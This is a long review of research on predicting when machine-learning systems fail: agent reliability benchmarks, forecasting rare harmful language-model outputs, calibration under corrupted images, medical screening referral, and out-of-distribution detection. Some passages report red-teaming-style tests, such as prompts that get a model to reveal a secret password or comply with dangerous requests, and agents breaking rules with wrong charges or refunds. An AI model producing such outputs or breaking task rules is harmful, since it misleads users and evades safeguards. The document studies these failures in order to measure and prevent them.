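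Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run, even though the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but some still failed when the instructions were reworded. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations involved wrong charges or refunds.

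Recent models, especially Anthropic's, were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that they estimated more accurately how often they would succeed. Discrimination, a model's ability to tell which tasks it has failed, did not improve noticeably on GAIA, and some of the newest models were worse at it than their predecessors. On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved, but from a low level. For most models, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence raised accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

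Some of the apparent overconfidence came from flaws in the benchmark. The researchers removed 24 τ-bench tasks that had problems such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was higher on the remaining 26 tasks than on the full set, and calibration was much better. Suppose an agent solves all 50 tasks with 95% confidence, but faulty answer keys mark ten of its answers wrong. Its measured accuracy is then 80%, so it looks overconfident by 15 points even though it was slightly underconfident.

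The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks and that they ran each with only one type of agent software. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and the model that judges safety can make mistakes. Turning off randomness may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use. τ-bench is also small, with 26 tasks. If an agent has trouble with only four of them, its AUROC depends almost entirely on its confidence in those four.

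Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether anyone can predict their failures. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that reliability will come with enough capability. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it is calibrated if it always reports 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks, and that developers keep designing harder benchmarks.

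The objection also has some force below perfect accuracy, because fewer errors mean less harm even if nobody can predict them. The study's overall score partly reflects accuracy too, through its measure of predictability, which is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that always reports its true success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 on this measure if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time, even though its confidence never distinguishes a success from a failure. The small rise in overall reliability is therefore more striking, since better accuracy alone should have raised the score.

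### Forecasting failures from near misses

A model can pass a test even if some of the prompts had a small chance of making it fail. For example, a language model that normally refuses a dangerous request may comply once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use each prompt's probability of causing a failure to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. In most of their experiments, they calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the model to produce it.

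They convert each prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is. They then fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts. If the points lie on a line, the logarithm of p shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2%) for one prompt in 10,000 and about 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7%) for one in 100,000.

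Small probabilities also add up across many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk as well as the highest probability for any single prompt.

One test of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the method forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

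If forecasts are accurate only to within a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, while real ones can be millions of times larger. The method assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same source as the test prompts, but attackers may change their prompts in response to the model.

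Even when the test prompts come from the same source as later prompts, the forecast can fail if the riskiest prompts belong to a rare kind that the test misses. Schwarzer and Niekum used the forecasting method on real user prompts marked as toxic to predict the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

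The researchers' remedy is to change the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They extrapolate from the small set to forecast failures in the large one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's errors. However, adjustments that make failures more likely can also improve the forecasts. In one experiment without a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore ignores any adjustment meant to raise a prompt's risk.

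The largest improvement came in a game where a language model has to keep a password secret. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts contained about three. On passwords not used in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only reduced risk. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the method cut the error by a factor of 14, slightly less than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for better performance. After a further correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training. On the toxic prompts, a version of the method that changed the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of 3.2.

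Lower risk scores don't guarantee a safer model. The password score depends only on the first token of a reply, so a model could learn to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a version of the game with stricter instructions. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them. The retrained model never did, but neither did a model trained only to reduce risk.

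The largest model trained in the study had 8 billion weights, and most of the tasks were artificial. The method also needs a deployment-sized set of training prompts, and the study tested it only on new examples of the kinds of task used in training. If both the training prompts and the later test lacked a dangerous kind of prompt, the forecast could still be far too low.

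## Experiments with degraded and extreme inputs

Researchers can also take inputs with known answers, degrade them by a set amount, and measure how many more errors the network makes and whether its warning signal rises with the errors. The correct answers stay the same, so any extra errors come from the change in the inputs.

### Corrupted photographs

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports an early large comparison of ordinary softmax confidence with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several other approximations to Bayesian inference. The researchers applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five levels of intensity, to two collections of photographs, one with ten classes and one with 1,000.

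Accuracy fell as the corruption grew stronger, and calibration worsened for every method. Calibration can worsen even when confidence falls along with accuracy. For example, a network might be right 90% of the time on sharp images, with an average confidence of 90%. If blur cuts its accuracy to 60% but its confidence only to 80%, someone relying on the confidence would think the error rate had doubled, when it had quadrupled.

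Accuracy declined gradually on average, but this doesn't show whether individual failures were sudden. If a network starts misclassifying each of 1,000 images at a different level of blur, accuracy over the whole set can fall smoothly even though each failure is abrupt.

Temperature scaling, which engineers tune on undegraded images, kept the networks well calibrated under slight but not strong corruption. In a separate test on online advertising data, the researchers replaced some of the category codes at random, and temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than no correction.

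Ensembles had the highest accuracy on corrupted photographs and the best calibration under strong corruption. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't bring this improvement, so the advantage didn't come from size alone. An ensemble of five networks was enough to get most of it. The methods ranked differently on handwritten digits. The method with the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits, a Bayesian approximation, was confidently wrong least often on rotated ones, but the researchers had difficulty getting it to work on larger problems.

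### Counting the errors that get through

A well-calibrated signal may not rank errors as more uncertain than correct answers. Research groups had also tested their signals in different ways. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared signals from several of these groups on the same task, detecting a classifier's errors.

Their main score averages the error rate among the remaining answers as the system withholds more and more of its least confident ones. A method can lower this score by preventing errors or by giving them lower confidence than correct answers. They did not rely on AUROC alone because a method that changes the classifier can raise AUROC while making the system worse, for example by causing 50 additional errors that all have very low confidence.

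One method in the comparison trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class. On ordinary photographs in 100 classes, it had a higher AUROC than dropout. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and its average error rate among the remaining answers was lower (6.7% versus 7.3%).

No method from the literature beat plain softmax confidence across the full set of tests. Softmax confidence, with or without dropout, was the best or nearly the best signal on every test except those with new classes. The table gives the average error rate among the remaining answers for a vision transformer, a large image network pretrained on another dataset.

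| Signal | Ten-class photographs | The same, corrupted | Tissue slides, familiar hospitals | Tissue slides, another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.095% | 0.98% | 0.009% | 6.3% |
| Softmax confidence averaged over dropout runs | 0.086% | 1.8% | 0.005% | 30.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.148% | 1.6% | 0.123% | 9.5% |

Dropout was slightly better than plain softmax confidence on familiar slides but nearly five times worse on slides from another hospital. An engineer who had only the familiar slides would have chosen the wrong signal for the new hospital. In a smaller, older type of network, the two signals performed about equally at the new hospital (14.3% for plain confidence and 15.1% with dropout), so the result depends on the network as well as the method.

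The experiment also casts doubt on the division into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If disagreement between dropout runs is a good measure of epistemic uncertainty, it should be especially useful under distribution shift. But on corrupted photographs from ten classes, the smaller network's average error rate was 8.8% with this signal, higher than the 8.1% with the average entropy of the runs, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

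Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make a good uncertainty signal much less reliable. A computer stores each probability with limited precision, so one that is extremely close to 1 becomes exactly 1. Many right and wrong answers then tie for the highest confidence. The researchers computed softmax confidence at three precisions for the same set of answers from a vision transformer with 98.8% accuracy on the ten-class photographs. The AUROC was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with the usual 32 bits, and 0.693 with 16 bits.

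### When referral stops helping

An uncertainty signal can keep some ability to rank errors even as referrals based on it become much less useful. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) studied a network that labels each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background. The system refers the most uncertain pixels in each image to a person. Mildly degraded images had slight noise and blur, while strongly degraded images had much more of both and a quarter of the resolution.

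| Degradation | Overlap with the true vessels | AUROC of the signal | Reduction in error rate from referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

An overlap of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no match. The last column compares the error rate among the pixels the system keeps with the error rate before referral. Mild degradation reduced overlap by about a third and removed most of the benefit of referral. Under strong degradation, overlap collapsed, but the AUROC was no lower than under mild degradation.

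Maganti attributes the limited benefit under strong degradation to most pixels being wrong, which would leave few good pixels to keep. That may not be true, because the paper gives no pixel error rate for this test, and a low overlap doesn't imply that most pixels are wrong. Vessels typically cover only 10–15% of a retinal image. Suppose they cover 12,000 of 100,000 pixels, and the network marks 1,560 pixels as vessel, 1,260 of them correctly. The overlap is 2 × 1,260/(12,000 + 1,560), or 0.186, but only 11% of all pixels are wrong.

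Another possible explanation is that the network confidently labelled many vessels as background. Those errors would have low uncertainty, so the system wouldn't refer them. Maganti describes these missed vessels as the errors that matter most in screening, and warns that no rule based on uncertainty can detect them.

The exact figures are uncertain because the test set had only 20 images. For dropout with 30 runs on undegraded images, the AUROC was 0.722 in one of the paper's experiments and 0.838 in another. That gap is slightly larger than the drop from 0.765 to 0.655 under strong degradation.

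The signal degraded less when the photographs came from other collections, with different cameras and patients. Overlap fell from 0.791 to about 0.73, while the AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.846 on one collection and 0.835 on the other. This suggests that a signal can remain useful after a moderate change of equipment even if artificial blur and noise degrade it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for diabetic eye disease. On 366 validation photographs from the network's own dataset, referring the 73 most uncertain left no missed cases among the rest. On a different dataset, referring about 20% of the photographs still left 519 missed cases. The paper attributes this to weak ranking as well as poor calibration, so rescaling the probabilities would not have solved the problem. A network trained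 on the second dataset did better there, and referral reduced its missed cases from 129 to 72.

A small change in the source of the images can also be harder to detect than a large one. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation Under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction*, Xu, Wang and Fan (2026) trained a network to detect glaucoma and tested whether several signals could pick out photographs from other collections. On the most similar collection, softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than guessing, because the unfamiliar photographs tended to have lower uncertainty than the familiar ones. Dropout reached 0.64. Their own method, which compares two reconstructions of the image from different layers of the network, reached 0.87. These scores measure how well each signal detects photographs from other collections, not wrong diagnoses.

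Some developers now warn users about such limits. *SpatialUQ* (2026), which proposes a signal for image models whose internal workings are hidden, advises against relying on it under severe shift or for small, localised lesions. Even on a standard collection of chest X-rays, the 1,091 images with the highest warnings included 640 errors, only about a tenth of the total.

### Detectors whose uncertainty barely rises

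An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names them. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) tested three detectors on ordinary photographs and on six kinds of unusual picture, including bad weather, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. The table shows the results with dropout for ordinary photographs and tattoos. The detection score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed objects and false detections.

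| Detector | Detection score, ordinary → tattoo | Average entropy, ordinary → tattoo | Rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 → 0.064 | 0.796 → 1.569 | 97% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 → 0.156 | 0.0092 → 0.0112 | 22% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 → 0.137 | 0.094 → 0.125 | 33% |

All three detectors lost more than two thirds of their score. Entropy nearly doubled for Faster R-CNN but rose much less for the other two. In bad weather, RT-DETRx's score fell from 0.449 to 0.393 while its entropy rose by less than 1%.

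Even Faster R-CNN's entropy didn't follow its performance closely. The model scored worse on sketches (0.059) than on handmade objects (0.102), but its entropy was lower on sketches (1.310) than on handmade objects (1.505). An operator watching the average entropy would have wrongly concluded that the handmade objects were harder.

Müller and colleagues interpret the small rise in the other two detectors as overconfidence, but the rise may be small partly because of how they calculated entropy. Faster R-CNN assigns probabilities that sum to one across all the classes. The other two detectors make a separate yes-or-no judgement about each class, and the researchers average the entropy of these judgements across classes.

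This collection has 80 classes, so a detector that is completely undecided about "dog" and certain about every other class has an average entropy of 1/80, or 0.0125. An average near 0.01 is therefore compatible with serious doubt about one class. YOLOv8x averaged 0.0092 even on ordinary photographs, so if most of its doubt concerned a single class, its average entropy could not rise much.

The averages also leave out objects that a detector misses entirely, because if it doesn't draw a box around a pedestrian, there is no prediction whose uncertainty could be measured. The researchers discarded boxes below a chosen confidence before calculating entropy, which also removed some of the most doubtful detections. They didn't test how well entropy ranked right and wrong detections in the unusual pictures, so a small rise in the average doesn't prove that the signal was useless there. But an alarm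 based on average entropy might not go off when performance collapses.

### Warnings learned from past errors

Engineers can also train a second network on the first one's past successes and failures to predict when the first will be wrong. In *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions of the possible classes. They trained ViLU, an existing warning network, on ordinary photographs, then tested it on corrupted photographs and on artistic renditions such as cartoons.

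| Test images | CLIP's accuracy | AUROC of ViLU | AUROC of a simple signal from CLIP's matching scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 66.7% | 0.895 | 0.808 |
| Artistic renditions | 74.3% | 0.782 | 0.783 |
| Corrupted photographs | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.721 |

ViLU was clearly better than the simple signal on ordinary photographs, but it lost almost all of that advantage on the other images. On the corrupted images, both CLIP's predictions and ViLU's warnings got worse. More surprisingly, CLIP was more accurate on the artistic renditions than on ordinary photographs, but ViLU was worse at identifying CLIP's errors on them. In one example, ViLU gave cartoon pictures of a lynx high warning scores whether or not CLIP had recognised the animal. A warning network trained on past errors can therefore fail on images that the model it monitors still handles well.

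Corrupting the images did less damage on a set of small photographs in ten classes, where ViLU's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.950.

Zhou and colleagues propose a warning network that adjusts as new images arrive. It keeps a running estimate of where each class lies among CLIP's features. The updates don't need correct answers because they rely on the system's own estimate of each image's class. The network's AUROC was 0.924 on ordinary photographs, 0.905 on artistic renditions and 0.863 on corrupted photographs, a much smaller decline than ViLU's. However, if the system kept placing one kind of image in the wrong class, the updates could make those images look increasingly normal.

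The comparison between methods also needs checking because the paper reports the same AUROC on ordinary and corrupted photographs for two of the older methods, 0.807 for one and 0.751 for the other. This could be a copying error, but it wouldn't affect the results for ViLU or the new method.

### A severe error with the uncertainty of a mild one

The experiments so far mostly count every error equally. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) looked at how serious the errors were in a network that grades diabetic eye disease on a four-point scale. They ran each photograph through the network 30 times with randomly varied weights and measured the disagreement among the runs using mutual information.

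The average mutual information was 0.024 when the network graded the most severe disease as healthy, and 0.027 when it graded the same disease one step too low. After the first error, a patient who urgently needs treatment could be sent home. After the second, the patient would still be referred, since the top two grades both require treatment. Referring every case with mutual information above 0.025 would catch a typical case of the milder error but miss a typical case of the more serious one.

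Like the risk measures in Capsa, mutual information does not measure how harmful an error would be. Using it to detect errors in general can still prevent catastrophic failures, but the worst errors will not necessarily have the highest scores.

Whether the signal would have caught either error in practice depends on how the two averages compare with the values for correct grades. If nearly all correct grades had a mutual information below 0.01, a threshold at that level would catch typical cases of both errors, but a doctor still couldn't use it to decide which to review first.

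One response is to combine the probabilities with a table of harms, as described earlier. Toure and Stephens instead calculate a separate warning for each class:

warning for class k = (variance of the class's probability across runs) / (2 × its average probability)

Dividing each class's variance by twice its mean probability keeps the signal sensitive to rare classes. If the probability of severe disease averages 0.06 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the warning for that class is 0.0009/0.12, or 0.0075. For a class with the same standard deviation and an average probability of 0.60, it is only 0.00075. A system can then refer patients using only the warnings for the two grades that need treatment.

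When entropy was used to refer 20% of the photographs, the network graded 40.1% of the remaining patients who needed treatment as not needing it. That share fell to 33.9% with mutual information and to 30.2%, still nearly a third, with the new class-specific warning.

The improvement also depended on how the researchers varied the weights. When they used dropout instead, the class-specific warning was barely better than mutual information over the full range of referral rates. Another of their measures, which detects probability shifting between a safe grade and a dangerous one from run to run, did much better than both.

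### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Extreme weather provides a natural version of these experiments, and the most extreme events are often the most harmful. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one such model, FourCastNet, with and without Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones in the training data. They then tested the model on Category 5 storms, the strongest class.

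All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the version trained without strong cyclones predicted Category 5 storms that were too weak. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a problem. When the researchers removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean region, the model kept some ability to forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

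*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared several leading AI models with a conventional model that calculates the weather from physical equations. The conventional model had smaller errors on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models tended to predict extremes that were too mild, and their errors were larger when an event broke the record by more.

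These forecasts fail gradually and in a predictable direction, unlike a classifier that jumps from one label to another. But the models in these comparisons give a single forecast without a confidence, so nothing in the output for a dangerous storm marks it as unreliable. An ensemble might not help, since all its members could agree on a forecast that was too weak. A forecaster could instead treat any prediction near the limit of the training data as a possible underestimate, but this would produce false alarms for storms that get no stronger than that.

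## Experiments with unfamiliar kinds of input

The degraded photographs mostly showed objects from classes the networks were trained on. Other experiments use inputs from a new source, or objects from a class that was not in the training data.

### Capsa's own tests

Lolla and colleagues tested Capsa on a network that estimates the distance to every point in a photograph. They trained it on about 27,000 indoor images with measured distances, then computed an uncertainty score for each image in a new set of indoor and outdoor driving images. The AUROC here is the chance that an outdoor image gets a higher score than an indoor one.

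| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.8855 |
| Predicted variance | 0.9798 |
| Dropout | 0.9986 |
| Autoencoder with dropout | 0.9988 |
| Ensemble | 0.9989 |

The ensemble ranked about one pair in 900 the wrong way round, and the autoencoder about one in nine. But indoor and outdoor images are easy to tell apart because they differ in light, colour, camera, objects and typical distances. A program that only looked for sky and road might do well. The test shows that the signals rise after a drastic change of scene, which could help if somebody took an indoor robot outside. It doesn't show whether they would rise in an unfamiliar kind of room, or whether they can identify which indoor estimates are wrong.

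The scores are also too close to 1 to show whether combining signals helps. Adding the autoencoder to dropout raised the AUROC by 0.0002, far less than the reported margin of 0.0024. On eight standard regression datasets, Lolla and colleagues used a score that rewards both accurate predictions and suitable uncertainty. The combination beat both of its parts on four datasets. An ensemble, which took longer to train, beat the combination on all eight.

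The paper's other experiments are mostly demonstrations. In one, the researchers relabelled a fifth of the handwritten 7s in a dataset as 8s, and the mislabelled digits had the highest aleatoric uncertainty. In another, a face-detection network was less accurate on faces with rare combinations of features. These faces often had darker skin or dim lighting, but the network's epistemic uncertainty was highest for faces with sunglasses, hats or coloured light. The researchers also altered indoor images to mislead the depth network. The uncertainty score separated altered images from originals better when the alterations were larger.

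### Slight and large changes of shape

A test on car bodies shows how much the size of a change in the input matters. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA studied networks that replace a slow physics simulation by predicting air pressure and friction over a car's surface. They trained the networks on 3,252 fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and tested them on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and 100 estate cars.

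The researchers compared dropout, an ensemble of five networks, and a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process is a statistical model that replaces the network's last layer and compares an input's features with learned reference points. The percentages below are changes relative to fastbacks.

| Signal | AUROC, notchbacks | AUROC, estates | Pressure error, notchbacks | Pressure error, estates | Uncertainty, estates |
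|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.51 | 0.72 | +5% | +24% | +4% |
| Dropout | 0.45 | 0.65 | +5% | +18% | +3% |
| Ensemble | 0.56 | 0.88 | +4% | +35% | +11% |

No method detected notchbacks reliably better than chance, but this did little harm because pressure errors rose by only 4–5%. Errors in drag, the quantity a designer is more likely to need, were smaller on notchbacks than on fastbacks (4.3% against 5.7% for the ensemble).

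Estates were easier to detect and also caused larger errors. Uncertainty rose much less than error, and rescaling can't correct this because multiplying every uncertainty by the same number doesn't change the percentage rise.

The researchers saw the same mismatch with aircraft wings. They trained networks on wings tilted between about −2.5 and 12.5 degrees and tested them up to 2.5 degrees outside that range. The Gaussian process separated the new angles from the familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.85. But after the researchers calibrated its uncertainty on familiar angles, its errors at the new angles were typically 4.7 times as large as predicted. An engineer could have used the signal to spot many unfamiliar cases, but not to judge how wrong the predictions were.

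### Features that a classifier never needed

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors fail because they don't measure whether an input came from a different source than the training data, which is a more basic problem than the size of the change. Feature distance measures whether an input produces unusual features, and softmax confidence measures how strongly the network's output favors one of its classes over the others. Training rewards a classifier only for features that separate its classes, which is why the cat-and-dog classifier described earlier can label an airplane a cat or a dog with high confidence.

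In one experiment, a network trained on small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those classes. The Mahalanobis distance of an image's features from the training classes was barely better than guessing at distinguishing dogs from the familiar classes (AUROC 0.537), because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The network had presumably learned something like "furry animal", which was enough to tell a cat from a truck. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, was about as confident that dogs were trucks as it was that real trucks were.

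The researchers also estimated how often this happens in networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using a network's features. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from unfamiliar examples that a real detector would not have. If the oracle reaches an AUROC of 0.93 on new images, they count the remaining 0.07 as error that no detector using those features could avoid. This may overestimate the unavoidable error, since a more flexible classifier might extract more from the same features. Still, on difficult collections even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly.

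A detector can also fail when the features contain the necessary information, because it has no information about which features matter. Suppose a network has 500 independent features, and an unfamiliar image differs from the training data by two standard deviations on only five of them. For familiar images, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. Those five differences add only 20, so the unfamiliar image hardly stands out. If the detector used just the five relevant features, familiar images would average 5, with a standard deviation of about 3, and an extra 20 would be obvious.

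Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful directions among the features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and a choice that helped with one collection of images made detection worse on others.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap for text, documents and images. On posts about Mac hardware, a topic absent from training, detectors given no unfamiliar examples had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.60, while a linear classifier given the labels reached 0.88. A low score can also result from a flawed test. One detector scored 0.326 on office memos, far below chance, because memos were labelled as unfamiliar in the test although the network had trained on them. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network,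 the detector scored 0.911.

Softmax confidence is also an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, networks were as confident about pictures of striped patterns, which belong to none of the 1,000 classes, as about familiar images. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar collections, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

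### Why the usual remedies fall short

One remedy is to train the network to give every class the same probability on a set of unfamiliar images. When Li and colleagues did this, detection improved for most datasets of new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the added images. The network also became less accurate on familiar classes in new conditions, by more than 10% on the datasets they tested. The training had lowered its confidence on a wide range of images, including some it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

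Adding a separate class for unfamiliar objects works only if the class's training examples resemble the unfamiliar objects the network meets later. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

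Ensembles and Bayesian methods are supposed to help by measuring epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty is about which weights are right, so it shrinks as familiar data accumulate. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier has a single weight w, and an airplane has a feature value of 10, so the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by 10w. After a little training, the plausible values of w are 0.3 plus or minus 0.5. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 95% at w = 0.3 but only 12% at w = −0.2, so the plausible classifiers disagree, which serves as a warning. With 100 times as much data, the range narrows to 0.3 plus or minus 0.05. Every plausible classifier now gives "dog" between about 92% and 97%, so they no longer disagree, even though the airplane is as unfamiliar as before.

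The researchers observed this effect when they applied a Bayesian method to the last layer of a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network.

The argument is strongest when more data determine the weights, as they do for a single layer on fixed features. Whole networks can fit the same data equally well and still make different predictions on other inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues found with 50 image classifiers. In Young's example of the hidden switch, unlimited data from one place did not reduce the uncertainty at the other. Disagreement between networks therefore need not disappear as data grow. But the networks still disagree only about which familiar label fits, and they can all choose the same wrong one, as when five networks label a dog a cat.

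Larger networks help. On a difficult collection of unfamiliar images, a detector based on softmax confidence accepted 83% with a small network and 56% with the largest one tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on a huge collection of internet images. Even with that network, the oracle left an error of more than 5%, and ordinary detectors did considerably worse. Some networks improved sharply because their pretraining had included the collection the unfamiliar images came from, which made those images less unfamiliar.

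Another idea is to skip the classifier and model how common each kind of image is, but it is hard to decide what counts as a kind. In a dataset that is half dogs, split evenly among 1,000 breeds, and half cats, split evenly among 10, each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the images and each cat breed 5%. A model that learned these frequencies would rate every dog as 100 times rarer than every cat, which would not help detect an unfamiliar input such as an airplane.

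### Detecting novelty or detecting errors

Li and colleagues assume that a detector should recognise unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues had already argued that it should detect errors instead. They compared six monitors in 54 tests, and which monitor looked best depended on whether the monitors were ranked by how well they detected unfamiliar images or how well they detected errors.

They also simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because the network also misclassified some familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or pixelated, the detector missed more errors and rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

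The share of errors that a novelty detector misses depends heavily on the mix of inputs. Suppose a network is 93.7% accurate on 1,000 familiar images, so it gets 63 wrong. If the test adds 1,000 images of new classes, all of which the network must get wrong, a perfect novelty detector catches 1,000 of the 1,063 errors and misses about 6%. If the test adds only 10 such images, the detector catches 10 of 73 errors and misses about 86%. A benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images can therefore make novelty detection look much more protective than it would be where new classes are rare.

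The two positions differ less than they seem to. A classifier is always wrong about inputs from new classes, so detecting those inputs is part of detecting errors. Li and colleagues themselves say that when a familiar object appears in new conditions, a correct answer is often better than an alarm. *TrustLoRA* (Zhu and Zhang, 2025) combines the two aims by proposing that a model should accept changed inputs that it recognises correctly, and reject both those it misclassifies and inputs from new classes.

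By that standard, a monitor should accept the unfamiliar notchbacks and overexposed cat described earlier and reject the familiar frog. Grading monitors by the network's errors seems better, but it requires correct answers for inputs like those the network receives in use, and those answers are scarcest for inputs nobody anticipated. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend including unfamiliar images in tests of error detection.

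A detector designed for novelty may also be a poor detector of errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies that found this. One response is to accept an answer only if both the novelty score and the softmax confidence are good enough. Li, Sha and colleagues tested this in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, counting every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. For an ImageNet network, adding Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence cut the average error rate among accepted answers from 9.8% to 7.7% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones. When they were similar, the rate fell only from 24.1% to 22.6%. Mahalanobis distance alone was slightly worse than softmax confidence alone in both cases.

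Those figures assume that engineers pick the best pair of thresholds for the test images, which they couldn't do in advance. In a more realistic trial on a smaller network, the researchers chose thresholds using one unfamiliar collection and applied them to another. They used a score out of 100 that rewards accepting correct answers and rejecting everything else. Using two signals scored 26.0, and using softmax confidence alone scored 24.4. Choosing the thresholds on the test images would have raised the two-signal score to 31.9.

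### What the best detectors achieve now

Detection of images very different from the training data has improved greatly. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.884 for softmax confidence and 0.637 for Mahalanobis distance with ResNet-50, an older network, on photographs from the nature collection iNaturalist. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.998 on plants from iNaturalist with EVA02-L, a much stronger network.

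They tried 21 detectors with EVA02-L on 15 collections of unfamiliar images. The table below shows four of these collections. Its last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that the best detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 0.998 | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a hand-checked collection of other objects | 0.967 | 16.9% |
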